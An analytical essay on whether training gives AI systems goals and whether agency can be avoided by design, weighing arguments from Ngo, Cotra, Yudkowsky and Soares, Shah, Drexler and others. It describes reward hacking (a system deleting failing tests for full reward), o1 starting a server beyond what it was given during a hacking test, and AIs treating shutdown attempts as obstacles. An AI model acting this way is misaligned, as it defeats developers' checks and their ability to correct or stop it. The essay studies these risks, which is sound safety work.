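# If AI goals come from training, can agency be left out by design?

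## How training is said to give an AI goals

Chatbots, coding assistants and other modern AI systems run on neural networks, which are mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose a way of scoring the network's outputs, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the scores. This process is called training. Some AI safety researchers argue that it will eventually produce systems that pursue goals, including goals their developers never intended.

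Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argued that training can give an AI goals in an academic paper, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). The researcher Ajeya Cotra made the case through a story about an imaginary company in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented it to a general audience in the third chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). All of them give training a central role, which raises the question of whether different training could leave the goals out.

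### What each stage of training adjusts

Suppose a company asks an AI system to repair a failing software project. The program no longer builds, a third of the automated tests that check its behaviour fail, and the engineer who wrote most of it has left. The system can read and edit files, run commands and see the results. How it approaches the job depends on what training has adjusted it towards, which differs from one stage of training to the next.

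In pretraining, the first stage, the network reads an enormous quantity of text, including computer code, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. If it gave probability $p$ to the one that actually came next, its score is $\log p$, which is close to zero for a confident right guess and very negative for a confident wrong one. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page of their book's online companion, that with a logarithmic score the network does best by reporting its real probabilities. Scoring by $p$ itself would push it to report certainty about whatever looked most likely.

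Pretraining therefore pushes a network towards predicting whatever people wrote. Given the failing project, the network would be good at guessing the next line of a file or the wording of the next bug report. Its score doesn't depend on whether the line fixes anything, so where programmers tend to write bad patches, the accurate prediction is a bad patch. Prediction can still take considerable skill. The companion page *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* gives the example of a transcript in which a student questions a physics professor. To predict a novel answer well, a network needs some ability to reason about physics.

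Next, developers often fine-tune the network on demonstrations, which is called imitation learning. They record people doing the kind of work they want the network to do, and adjust the weights so that the network, given what a person saw, produces what that person did. For software repair, the records might be the commands and edits of engineers fixing other projects, and the score measures how closely the network's output matches the engineer's. Cotra puts her imaginary AI through this stage, and expects it to then do roughly what a person would do at a computer, rather than press keys at random.

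Reinforcement learning does away with the record to match. The system acts, and its actions earn a number, the *reward*. A *policy* is the rule that takes the system from what it has observed to what it does next; in practice the network is the policy. Activity comes in timesteps, each with an observation, an action and sometimes a reward, and an *episode* is the stretch of timesteps over which the training procedure adds up reward. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the episode ends at step $T$, training pushes the policy towards actions that raise the expected value of

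$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. Anything that happens after step $T$ does not enter the sum at all. The rewards themselves can come from a person's rating, the score in a game or the output of another model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Ngo and colleagues take as their standard case, developers train a second model on human ratings and use its estimates as the reward.

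The simplest way to apply this to the failing project would be to let the system work for a few hours, run all the tests at the end, and set the reward to the share that pass. That is outcome-based training: the reward depends on the result, however the system got there. (Cotra's own list of rewards for writing software is more mixed. It includes how efficiently the code runs and whether a compiler or reviewer catches bugs, but also how good the style looks to human evaluators.)

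In one attempt at the repair, the policy tries to install a missing library, gets an error, and stops. In a second attempt, it gets the same error, looks up the cause, finds an older version that works, and goes on to the next failure. Only the second earns much reward, so the update makes that whole pattern of behaviour more likely, including continuing after the error. A third attempt deletes the failing tests. If the reward is the share of the remaining tests that pass, this earns full marks too. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend.

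The reward is a number that the training procedure uses to change a system's weights, and the resulting policy may pursue a different goal that happened to go along with the reward during training. *IABIED Book Review*, a forum review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives an example from CoinRun, a simple video game. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always sat at the end of the level. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still ran to the end and rarely got the coin. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward did not favour the goal the researchers intended.

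### What counts as having a goal

Here, goal-directedness means reliably steering towards some outcome and adapting to obstacles. In *Learning to Want*, the companion page to their third chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares use "wanting" in almost the same sense and leave open whether an AI would have anything like human desires or feelings. Agency is goal-directedness expressed in a system's own choice of actions, and it likewise does not imply consciousness. Lawyers have started to use the idea in this sense. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that the law should give AI agents incentives of their own, for the purely practical reason that these systems make decisions in pursuit of goals.

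It is easy to say that something has a goal. The companion page *The Road to Wanting* starts with a rock rolling downhill, which a physicist might casually say "wants" to be lower, but a wall is enough to stop it. A thermostat comes a little closer to having a goal, since it brings the room back to the same temperature after somebody opens a window. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares gives an example he credits to Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might reasonably change their minds if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares says that something wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Wanting in this sense comes in degrees and can be limited to one setting; for example,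 a chess engine meets the criterion very well on a chessboard and nowhere else.

Ngo and colleagues use a stricter definition. A policy plans towards internally-represented goals if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. A thermostat doesn't qualify because it makes no predictions. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent from 2018 with three learned parts. One estimates the current state of the environment, another predicts the state that will follow a given action, and the third estimates the reward a state will bring. At every step, PlaNet generates many candidate sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the estimated reward along the way and refines the candidates accordingly. If the reward part has learned a robust representation of some desirable outcome, an observer can identify that representation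 as the goal. A single large network without separate parts might do the same thing implicitly in its weights. They say it is an open question how far existing networks do so.

In the software project, a system that gets the program working whatever is wrong with it is goal-directed by Soares's criterion. Finding out whether it also meets the stricter criterion would require looking inside the system. Where the goal came from is a separate question, and in this example the company supplied it by typing a request. Arbel and colleagues list user prompts and accumulated memories, along with pretraining and reinforcement learning, among the things that shape an AI's objectives. An argument from training has to explain the system's tendency to overcome obstacles to fulfilling a request, and any goals it has that nobody requested.

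### Definitions, theorems and training

Some people expect AI to have goals because they define intelligence as including goals. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering, so by their definition a fully intelligent machine steers. They don't mind if other people define the word differently. That seems right, since the definition settles very little. A superb predictor that steered nothing would meet only half of their definition, but it would predict just as well.

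Coherence theorems look firmer, but the best known, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, assumes an agent that already has preferences over outcomes. If its preferences between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, the agent chooses as though it were maximising an expected utility $\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $x_i$ and $u$ measures how much the agent prefers it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that anything pursuing some outcomes over others is either inefficient by its own standards or well described by beliefs and a utility function. The theorem does not show that a given piece of software will have preferences over outcomes, and a utility function that merely summarises a system's choices may be no more of a goal than the rock's.

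The training-based argument rests on the causal claim that the way developers train AI makes goal-directed policies more likely. This claim doesn't depend on what "intelligence" means or on the resulting preferences being tidy.

### The argument step by step

The argument begins with the work developers want AI to do. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, another companion page, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that curing Alzheimer's disease may need only good intuitions about drugs, and they are unsure about cancer. Curing ageing seems to them to require a system that is persistent and strategic, and that works out for itself what it needs to learn. They expect AI companies to keep pursuing harder problems, and therefore to move towards more driven systems. In *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, they say such systems would act as if they wanted things because doing so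 helps with winning, not because the systems resemble people.

Ngo and colleagues make a more technical argument. They say that planning towards a goal is often an efficient way to use limited data, and that it is particularly important to humans in tasks where early steps have consequences much later. They expect developers to build architectures that increasingly support planning, and training to teach models to use that support. The software project shows why this is plausible. Programs break in more ways than any training set could contain, so remembered fixes won't cover every fault. A policy that can predict what a change will do, and compare the result with a working program, can handle faults that were not in its training data.

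The next step is selection. Training updates strengthen whatever in the network led to high reward, including goal-directedness if it contributed, even if nobody intends this. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, in which ancestors who went after a hot meal or a sharper axe did better than those who sat looking at the water, and humans ended up with lasting desires. The analogy is good for outcome-based training because natural selection acts only on results, but for the same reason it is a rather poor guide to what imitation or pure prediction would produce.

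Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a case from AI itself. During a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's model o1 was given a challenge that relied on a server the programmers had forgotten to start. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), o1 found an open port, started the server itself and completed the challenge. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that o1 had been trained to solve puzzles in general, not to hack. The model obtained something it needed but hadn't been given, though only on one occasion and within one task. The episode doesn't show whether o1 was planning in Ngo and colleagues' sense, or how much of its persistence came from reinforcement learning and how much from examples of persistent programmers in the pretraining text.

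Ngo and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that, all else equal, policies are more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. A policy might learn the intended goal, or it might learn the goal of convincing human raters, who sometimes give high marks because of false beliefs. It might also come to aim at the recorded score itself, or at acquiring resources, which helps with so many tasks that training could reinforce it repeatedly. Cotra deliberately leaves open which goals her imaginary system ends up with. It may pursue reward, or it may have a jumble of motives that grew out of whatever drives raised its reward early on, such as a drive to finish certain tasks faster. She compares these motives to human desires for companionship and prestige, which evolution produced without producing a direct desire for genetic fitness.

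The argument also needs a step about scope, because a policy that aims only to have one project's tests pass by the end of the afternoon is not very alarming. Ngo and colleagues expect policies to learn goals that apply over long periods, at large scales and in unfamiliar situations, mainly because networks generalise. Their example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French as well. They add that a goal with fewer restrictions may be simpler for a network to represent, so it might learn "follow instructions" rather than "follow instructions up to a particular time step". In a note, they also cite a coherence-style argument from Yudkowsky that an agent maximising expected utility, even when nearly sure it has succeeded, still has a motive to make ever larger plans to become slightly surer.

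This is the most speculative part. A model that follows instructions in French is still only following instructions, which is quite different from having a goal that persists after the task ends. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that they are reasoning about things nobody has cleanly observed or formalised. They take no firm position on how far current networks have internal goals, and claim only that such goals will become much more extensive over time.

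### The training each author assumes

Ngo and colleagues assume that a single large model is pretrained and then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback on a wide range of computer-based tasks. They don't treat imitation as a separate stage, but they allow in a note that goals might arise without reinforcement learning, in a language model that has partly learned to mimic goal-directed people.

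Cotra assumes that a model is trained first by prediction, then by imitation, then by reinforcement learning on very varied tasks, with rewards from human judgement and automatic measures. She also assumes that the company wants the most powerful model it can get and picks training tasks to bring out long-range planning, because a model that could not find creative routes to open-ended goals would be a disappointment. She leaves out companies that stop at a model that imitates what a human would do, and methods that give feedback on a model's internal computation. She says that her conclusion depends on these assumptions, and grants that a different development path might spread planning across many narrow models.

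Yudkowsky and Soares start from the same sequence of prediction followed by reinforcement learning. They say that early models such as GPT-2 only predicted, and that reinforcement learning on success at tasks gave later models a quality of steering. But they also say that training for pure prediction would probably lead to steering eventually, because a good enough predictor has to direct its own attention and sometimes has to design experiments. So on Cotra's assumptions, much of the software-repair system's persistence comes from the tasks and rewards its developers picked, while Yudkowsky and Soares would expect something similar in a sufficiently capable predictor that had never been rewarded for fixing anything.

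## The case that agency is a choice of training

If much of an AI system's persistence comes from tasks and rewards that its developers chose, they could presumably choose others. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah drew this kind of conclusion in 2019. He had entered the field thinking that the main problem was to give AI the right utility function, because much of what he read assumed that a superintelligent system would maximise one. That assumption relied on coherence theorems. Others can exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences, the argument went, but nobody will be able to exploit a superintelligence, so the theorems must apply to it. On this view, the theorems settle everything about the system except which utility function it has.

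Shah thinks this conclusion is true but empty. Take any policy whatever, and let $h$ be a complete history of what the system observed and did. Then define

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one the policy would choose at that point} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The policy always scores 1, the highest possible score, so it maximises $U$. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function of this sort, and it won't resist being switched off. Every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, so saying that a superintelligence will maximise expected utility doesn't rule out any behaviour.

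Shah inferred from this that if mathematics forced a superintelligence to be goal-directed, the only recourse would be to make sure its goal was good. But if AI turns out goal-directed because people build it that way, they could try to build something else that does the same work. Shah did not claim to know how to build such a system, but he thought nobody knew enough to rule it out. He still expected people to build goal-directed AI by default.

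Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, thinks coherence arguments imply a pressure towards goal-directedness, even if they don't make it inevitable. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a forum post by a researcher at Convergence, describes one way this could happen. An imperfectly rational agent that can reflect on its own reasoning might see that it would get more of what it wants by becoming more rational. This only works if the agent already wants something. The pressure is therefore a good reason to worry about systems that are slightly goal-directed, but it doesn't explain how a system with no preferences would acquire some.

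### The argument in premises

Shah's inference is short. Spelled out, the case for leaving agency out by design looks something like this:

1. Whether an AI system is goal-directed depends on how developers train it, and does not follow from its being intelligent.
2. Some other way of training produces systems that are not goal-directed, or are goal-directed only to a harmless degree.
3. Those systems can do the work that people want advanced AI to do.
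4. Developers can choose to train them.

Even if AI goals come from training, developers may not be able to leave agency out. A weightlifter's muscles also come from training, but any programme for lifting heavier weights will build them. Whether agency can be left out depends on which part of the training produces it. Agency could be method-contingent, meaning it depends on how developers teach the system, or task-contingent, meaning it depends on what they teach the system to do.

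Suppose the company with the failing software project stops rewarding its system for the share of tests that pass and uses some other method. If the new system repairs unfamiliar projects just as well without steering towards anything, then the agency was method-contingent, and the company loses nothing by dropping it. If instead anything able to repair unfamiliar projects has to steer, agency still depends on training, but the company can avoid it only by giving up the repairs.

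Training can easily produce modest systems that are useful without pursuing goals, such as a program that sorts photographs. It is harder to do this at the level of ability that makes people worry about AI. The premise about other training and the premise about useful work must both be true of the same system at that level, because a method that avoids goals would not be enough if curing diseases required a different one.

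### Three meanings of "avoidable"

The claim that goal-directed AI is avoidable may mean only that a highly intelligent system can be trained without goals. One example would prove this, even if it were slow or expensive. The claim requires only the premise that some other training produces systems without goals, provided that this holds at high levels of intelligence.

A more useful claim is that such a system could compete with goal-directed ones. The premise about useful work matters for this claim. A system that took a month to repair the software project, with an engineer checking each line, would not be competitive if a goal-directed system took an afternoon.

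None of the four premises establishes that developers are likely to choose the alternative. Developers may be able to choose something and still not choose it, as the safety records of new industries show. And if a single badly aimed agent could do enormous damage, it wouldn't be enough for most developers to choose well. The last premise would have to be that nearly every developer able to build a dangerous agent will not build one, whether from caution or because somebody stops them.

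People easily confuse these meanings. Shah's 2019 inference supports only the claim that agency is avoidable in principle, which gives people a reason to look for a non-agentic version that can compete. He suggested that researchers who learned of the danger might be persuadable, but that was a hope about what they would do.

### Shah's four reasons to expect goal-directed AI

Shah discusses why people might build goal-directed AI even though no theorem shows that they must. The most important reason is economic efficiency. People have goals and want AI to help achieve them, so it is natural to build an AI that pursues those goals. Shah replies that the person and the AI *together* need to be directed at the goal, but the AI by itself need not be. In his example, a person decides each day what an assistant should do, and the assistant plans only how to do it that day. An engineer might tell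 it on Monday to get the program to build and on Tuesday to deal with the failing tests, while keeping the purpose of the whole project in her own head.

Shah says he is not calling this safe, and he thinks very powerful optimisation over a single day is probably dangerous. The assistant is also goal-directed from morning to evening by Soares's criterion. So the example shows at most that a very useful system could do without *long-term* goals. That would still matter a lot if the most frightening behaviour requires planning over months or years.

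Shah himself also raises a problem. When an AI is much more intelligent than the person directing it, it is efficient to let the AI make most or all of the decisions, and the AI may then look goal-directed after all. He later described the choice as a matter of degree, ranging from a new instruction every minute to a single instruction that lasts forever. Developers could move along this range according to how much competition they face, though competition may push them all in the same direction.

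In a later exchange, Shah offered Google Maps as an example of software that plans without pursuing anything, since it finds the route and a person does the driving. His critic replied that Google Maps works within a map somebody gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system has to build its own model of the world. The critic also argued that if the plan is too complicated for the person to understand, it hardly matters whether the person or the system carries it out. This second objection holds only where the person can't follow the plan, and people follow most routes well enough to notice an obvious error.

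The other half of the efficiency argument is that pursuing a goal can let a system do better than people. In one game, the Go program AlphaGo played the now famous move 37, which human players might never have thought of. Pursuing a goal is one of the few known ways to get such results, because the system can try anything that leads to a win, not just what people already do. Shah calls this a good argument, but he thinks researchers should investigate alternatives, such as a system that learns how people reason and then reasons that way for longer than they could, or one that remains unsure of the goal and asks when its options are very different. He doesn't show that either would find a move like move 37.

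Progress in reinforcement learning was another reason. Shah guessed that if any existing approach led to AI that could outperform people, it would be this one, and its mathematics describes an agent choosing actions to maximise reward. But he thought the agents of the time mostly repeated behaviour that had worked before and coped badly with anything new. He also noted that training happens in episodes, so one should expect goals that last only for an episode. To train an AI chief executive this way, a company would have to let it run firms from start to finish many times and collect the results. Shah concluded that developers would need a different method for such work, and that it might not produce goals.

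This answer has held up least well. Developers now use reinforcement learning on language models that have already learned a great deal, and these models perform much better in unfamiliar situations than the agents Shah had in mind. InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions in French is a small early example. Shah has since said that he now thinks simple, scaled-up reinforcement learning is more likely to produce very capable AI than he used to think. He says this has made him expect goal-directed systems more, although he still doesn't think it's clear that the method leads to them. His point about episodes does not depend on how well the agents of 2019 performed.

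Some people expect intelligent machines to have goals because humans, and perhaps animals, do. Shah answers that this is a correlation with a sample size of one. Counting octopuses, whose nervous systems evolved separately from ours, might make the sample a bit larger. But evolution produced every case through a blind search over a huge space of possibilities. Developers can use other methods, so he takes the example as little more than a reason to be wary of building AI by evolutionary search.

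The last reason is that the effects of a goal-directed AI may be easier to predict, just as you can predict that Magnus Carlsen will beat a weak player without knowing which moves he will make. Shah finds this a baffling reason to build one. If goal-directed AI tends to cause catastrophes, the advantage is that people could more easily foresee them. He adds that engineers usually know much more about a system than what it is aiming at, and can use that knowledge to predict its behavior better.

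### Drexler's services

Shah mostly argues that alternatives are worth searching for. Drexler (2019) claims to describe one, Comprehensive AI Services, in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Instead of a single agent that can do anything, he imagines a growing collection of systems that each perform some task, and some of them develop new systems. In his account, the collection can supply agents, but they don't drive progress, and he writes in a section heading that general-purpose agents "offer no compelling value".

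Drexler's favourite example is translation. A superb translator needs to know an enormous amount about the world, but the job is to turn one text into another, and it ends when that is done. Knowing how governments and banks work does not give the translator any reason to influence them. Drexler thinks that practical tasks in general are, or can be, "directly and naturally bounded in scope and duration". If so, the familiar worry that an AI will pursue instrumental goals (ones that help with many other goals, such as acquiring money or staying switched on) need not apply. A popular premise of that worry is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Drexler replies that this includes goals for which money and survival are useless.

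*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* discusses the work of the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who gives a good example of such a goal. An agent wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. If it stopped to hoard resources or improve its own mind, you would get your milk later. The post adds that a designer cannot refer to time itself, only to a clock, so an agent that wants to deliver the milk within the fewest ticks of your watch might begin by smashing the watch. Bounded tasks are common, but a designer with a bounded task in mind still has to convey it to the system through some measurable reward.

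According to the same post, a chess program is already an agent in a minimal sense, because it evaluates positions and acts to reach good ones. A collection of services would presumably contain many such minimal agents. So Drexler is best read as arguing that nobody needs agents with broad and lasting goals. He also warns in his section headings that AI services could help people build dangerous agents, and that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in the system as a whole need further study.

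Drexler wrote in *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that large language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated in 2019, but that his abstract model of how AI develops still fitted quite well four years later. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) argues that evolution selects whole organisms, which have to survive in order to reproduce, so every ability an animal has exists because it served that end. Machine learning selects weights, network designs and training procedures by how well they perform tasks, and the system's own survival is not part of the score. He compares the result to domestic animals, which breeders selected for being useful and pleasing, often leaving them less able to live in the wild.

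According to Drexler, this produces "responsive agency" by default, meaning that the system applies its intelligence to a task when somebody gives it one. For very large tasks, he proposes copying how organisations work. In the software project, some models would draw up alternative repair plans and others would criticise them. An engineer would choose a plan or ask for a better one. Another model would make the edits, with access to only this project and a limited budget, and others would check the result. Each model could be as clever as the company liked, because the limits apply only to what it may do.

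In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry draws on Drexler and goes further. He argues that the word "goal" covers two quite different things, the non-negotiable drives of evolved creatures and the narrow, programmed targets of digital systems, and that a language model will stay idle indefinitely if nobody asks it anything. The point about idleness is true, but not very reassuring. You can infer little about how a system will behave three hours into a hard task from what it does before it has one, and a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls a model repeatedly and acts on its outputs, can keep it from ever sitting idle. "Programmed" is also the wrong word for goals that come from training. The CoinRun agent, for example, learned to run to the end of the level and ignore the coin, though nobody programmed it to do so.

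Drexler's position is more careful than his title. He accepts that AI systems can act in goal-directed ways, even to preserve themselves, and calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on conditions such as reinforcement learning in an environment, imitation of goal-directed people, designs that preserve goals over time, and economic pressure. But developers already use reinforcement learning and human text, and they're under plenty of economic pressure. The essay gives good reasons not to expect an animal's survival instinct in an AI, but much weaker reasons not to expect the goals that Cotra and Ngo and colleagues describe, which come from rewards for completing tasks and can arise without any reward for survival.

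In January 2026 Drexler revised the essay and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. The new version says explicitly that arguments about instrumental goals are correct given their conditions. It adds that people who fear agents bear the burden of proving that dangerous agency emerges in *all* sufficiently capable AI, while Drexler only has to show that *some* designs and paths of development avoid it.

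That would be fair if the dispute were about what is possible in principle, but few of his opponents need such a strong claim. Cotra argues that one likely way of developing AI leads to disaster, and a safe design that nobody uses would not make her wrong. When the question is what developers will do, the burden is closer to the reverse, because an optimist needs nearly all powerful systems to be safe and a few exceptions would be enough to prove a pessimist right. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* makes a similar point about the 2019 report. If Drexler is right, people can develop very powerful AI without the dangerous kind of agency, but it doesn't follow that they will, or that a collection of services can do everything an agent can.

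### What the training-based argument concedes

Anyone who says that goals come from training has granted Shah something, though perhaps not most of what he wants. If goals followed from the definition of intelligence, or from a theorem, there would be no point in testing other kinds of training. But someone who relies on the effects of training has to consider each alternative.

Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. Starting with an apple, it will pay three pennies and end up with an apple. In his reply to Shah, Yudkowsky says that almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later outcomes will penalize such circular strategies, so the systems it produces will behave as if they had consistent preferences. This is a much better argument than the theorem alone, because it explains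 why the system would care about outcomes in the first place. But it assumes that developers grade outcomes, and Shah had suggested that they could perhaps train systems differently.

The concession that training on outcomes produces goals implies nothing about other kinds of training, just as the fact that smoking causes lung cancer doesn't mean that non-smokers never get it. Shah claims only that the alternatives are open, but it's easy to misread him as saying that they wouldn't produce goals. His own first example of an agent without goals was a system that imitates another agent, and Wei Dai promptly objected that an imitator of goal-directed people may need to become goal-directed to know what they would do in new situations.

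People differ in how much they concede beyond this. Cotra makes her conclusion conditional on the training she assumes, so she could accept Shah's inference without changing that conclusion. Ngo has gone further and suggested alternatives, proposing in a debate with Yudkowsky that narrow AI systems might help with alignment research, or that general ones might describe plans without carrying them out. Yoshua Bengio has proposed a predictor with no stake in what happens. None of them has to believe that the alternative would be as capable as an agent, or that companies would settle for it.

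Yudkowsky and Soares concede the least, since they expect even a pure predictor to end up steering toward outcomes if it is good enough. For highly capable systems, that amounts to denying that any kind of training leaves agency out. To support this, they need to argue that the difficulty of the work itself produces goals, because a pure predictor never receives the rewards for success that select for persistence.

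## The case that hard tasks bring goals under any training

To show that even a pure predictor would end up with goals, Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue from the work rather than from the rewards. Written out for some task $T$, the argument goes:

1. Any system that can do $T$ steers towards outcomes.
2. A training method $M$ produces a system that can do $T$.
3. So $M$ produces a system that steers towards outcomes.

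$M$ can be any training method, such as reward for results, imitation of experts or something nobody has thought of yet. Someone who accepts the first premise can still agree that goals come from training, since an untrained network steers towards nothing. But on this view agency depends on the task, and Shah's inference works only if it depends on the training method.

Nearly all the usual examples of training producing goals come from systems rewarded for results, so they are weak evidence about other training methods. If harder tasks make systems steer more strongly toward outcomes, and the training method makes little difference, a developer who wants a harmless system has to pick an easier task rather than a different method.

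Agency can also depend on both the task and the training method. The task might lead a system to pursue goals at all, while the method determines which goals it pursues and whether it continues after the task is done.

### Long tasks and persistence

In *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to AI as an extinction threat, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) states the first premise bluntly, claiming that solving problems over a long time horizon is "essentially the same thing" as goal-oriented behaviour. An AI shows goal-oriented behaviour in MIRI's sense if it persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a specific long-term outcome. MIRI wrote *The Problem* independently of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but the reasoning is similar.

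MIRI's example is Stockfish, the top chess program, which always plays to win and immediately makes a new plan if its opponent spoils the old one. MIRI thinks long tasks in a large and surprising world require the same combination of persistence and flexibility. A system needs general skill at anticipating and getting around obstacles, and a disposition to keep going. People who remarked that ChatGPT didn't seem to want anything also tended to remark that it was bad at large engineering projects, and MIRI thinks both remarks described the same fact. It adds that OpenAI's o1, which planned further ahead than earlier models, also acted more tenaciously.

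Soares had made much the same argument in 2023, using his "behaviorist sense" of wanting, in which a system wants whatever it reliably brings about despite obstacles. He pointed out that a system that switches targets at every obstacle won't reliably reach its original target. He called the connection between long-horizon ability and wanting almost tautological.

This makes the claim true more or less by definition, so it is very hard to deny and no training method can get around it. It also limits what we can conclude from it. Suppose a system repairs failing software projects over several weeks, whatever goes wrong. In Soares's sense, it wants working software. That doesn't settle whether it would object to a new instruction on the tenth day, or want anything at all after the last test passed.

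Soares also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that the wants a system needs to do well at a training target need not include wanting that target. Like Cotra, he points to human desires, which evolution produced without producing a direct desire to spread one's genes. If an AI's wants are a similar tangle, its developers will have built something very good at removing obstacles, and their attempts to switch it off will be obstacles. MIRI similarly reasons that an AI pushing a ball up a hill would treat a person in its way like a wall.

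The second claim makes the first one alarming. It is a prediction about what training produces in a network, and is far from a tautology, so different training might well produce something different.

### From curing cancer to consequentialism

None of this fully explains why a system couldn't complete a long task by relying on a large stock of good habits. Barnett and Gillen (2024) try to explain this in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, which they wrote at MIRI but present as their own views. They consider only AI that can do science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or curing cancer, or at least make such research about thirty times faster. At that speed, the AI does about 97% of the work.

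They begin by pointing out that nobody can write exact instructions for curing cancer, as you could for baking a cake. You can only write a test of success, such as whether a treatment removes every cancer cell from a patient and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed. They call such a task outcome-oriented.

Hard tasks also present new and varied obstacles. Someone designing a fusion rocket may have to test a supplier's steel and then find another supplier. A programmer tracing a bug may find that the fault is in the hardware. The successful responses may have nothing in common except that they lead to the desired result, so the more varied the obstacles, the harder it is to describe the right behaviour without referring to that result.

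The efficient way for a system to deal with all this is to store the desired outcome, wait to see what goes wrong, and work out a response then. Working out every response during training would take a vast amount of computation, mostly spent on obstacles that never turn up, and would leave the system helpless against an entirely new kind of obstacle. Barnett and Gillen conclude that a system able to do these tasks must have some way of recognising which actions lead to success. They call its behaviour *approximately consequentialist*.

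They also give a definition. Let $a$ be the system's early actions, $s$ the relevant facts about the world some time later, and $g$ whether the goal was achieved. The goal is consequentialist if

$$MI(a;\,g \mid s) \le \epsilon$$

where $MI$, the mutual information, measures how much learning one thing tells you about another, and $\epsilon$ is a small number. Once you know how things turned out, knowing what the system did tells you almost nothing more about whether it succeeded. "The program builds and runs correctly on Friday" is a goal like this. "Never delete a test" is the reverse: you check it by looking at the actions, and Friday's state of affairs adds nothing. Barnett and Gillen call rules of that sort constraints and expect real systems to have both.

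Their argument requires only enough goal-directedness to get the job done. People often give up on things, yet they have still reshaped the planet. They concede that AI that writes fairly simple code can be both useful and safe. They don't rule out constraints, but they expect shallow ones to fail under pressure, much as a ban on false statements still allows misleading ones. They claim that misaligned goals are likely under current methods, but not that a better design is impossible.

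The step about working out responses on the spot seems to be the best argument for task-contingent agency, partly because it applies equally to systems trained without rewards. A network that has learned to imitate scientists can't copy their response to a problem that no scientist has met. If it gets past the problem anyway, something in it must distinguish moves that help from moves that don't.

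But the definition doesn't specify how far away the later state is, so a goal about Friday qualifies, and so does a goal about the next century. The argument therefore supports goals that last as long as the task. For a cure for cancer that could mean years, which is bad enough, but only if a single system does the whole job. Companies complete ten-year projects with staff who are mostly trying to please a manager this quarter. In the discussion of Soares's post, one participant answered that wanting to please a manager is still wanting something, and that companies work because of it. That is true, though pleasing a manager is a much smaller goal than the company's.

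### A planner that only answers

A system that writes excellent long plans when asked, and otherwise does nothing, looks like a counterexample, because it seems to have the ability to solve hard problems without wanting anything. For example, a laboratory might ask it how to cure a certain cancer, and it would print ten thousand steps for the laboratory to carry out.

Soares doubts that such a plan could exist. A laboratory's next step depends on how the last experiment came out. If each of twenty experiments could have ten different results, a complete plan needs $10^{20}$ branches. Writing each branch would also require interpreting results that nobody has obtained yet, and sometimes rethinking the theory. Even chess is too complicated for a program to print its moves before the game starts. The only way to make the plan short enough is to include a step like "look at the actual results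 and think", so a useful plan must either contain a live reasoner or call on one. Alternatively, the system can receive each new result and return one step at a time, but then the system is itself the live reasoner, and saying that it only answers questions shouldn't reassure anyone.

The laboratory's own scientists could do the reasoning. A plan for them to try forty compounds in a certain order and then reconsider might be extremely valuable, and only the compounds would need watching. But the more of the thinking people do, the less the AI speeds up the work. At Barnett and Gillen's thirtyfold speed, people can do only about 3% of the work, which is not enough to make sense of every surprising result. Soares's reply is therefore strong for the most ambitious uses of AI but rather weak for many less ambitious but still useful ones.

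A different reply accepts that something has to reason as the results come in. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked how such a system would respond if you asked it which action would produce the most $X$, and then which would produce the most $Y$. If it answers both questions equally well, it is good at finding actions that lead to outcomes, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing $X$ or $Y$. Suppose a scaffold, the ordinary code around the model, gives it the previous day's results every morning and asks for the next step towards a cure. The whole arrangement steers towards a cure and recovers from setbacks, so it meets Soares's criterion, but the goal is in a line of text that anyone in the laboratory can quickly rewrite.

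A system can be able to plan without having a standing goal. Christiano thinks arguments for AI catastrophe depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. He accuses Soares of proving that capable systems have the kind of wants people can control, and then drawing conclusions that require the kind they can't.

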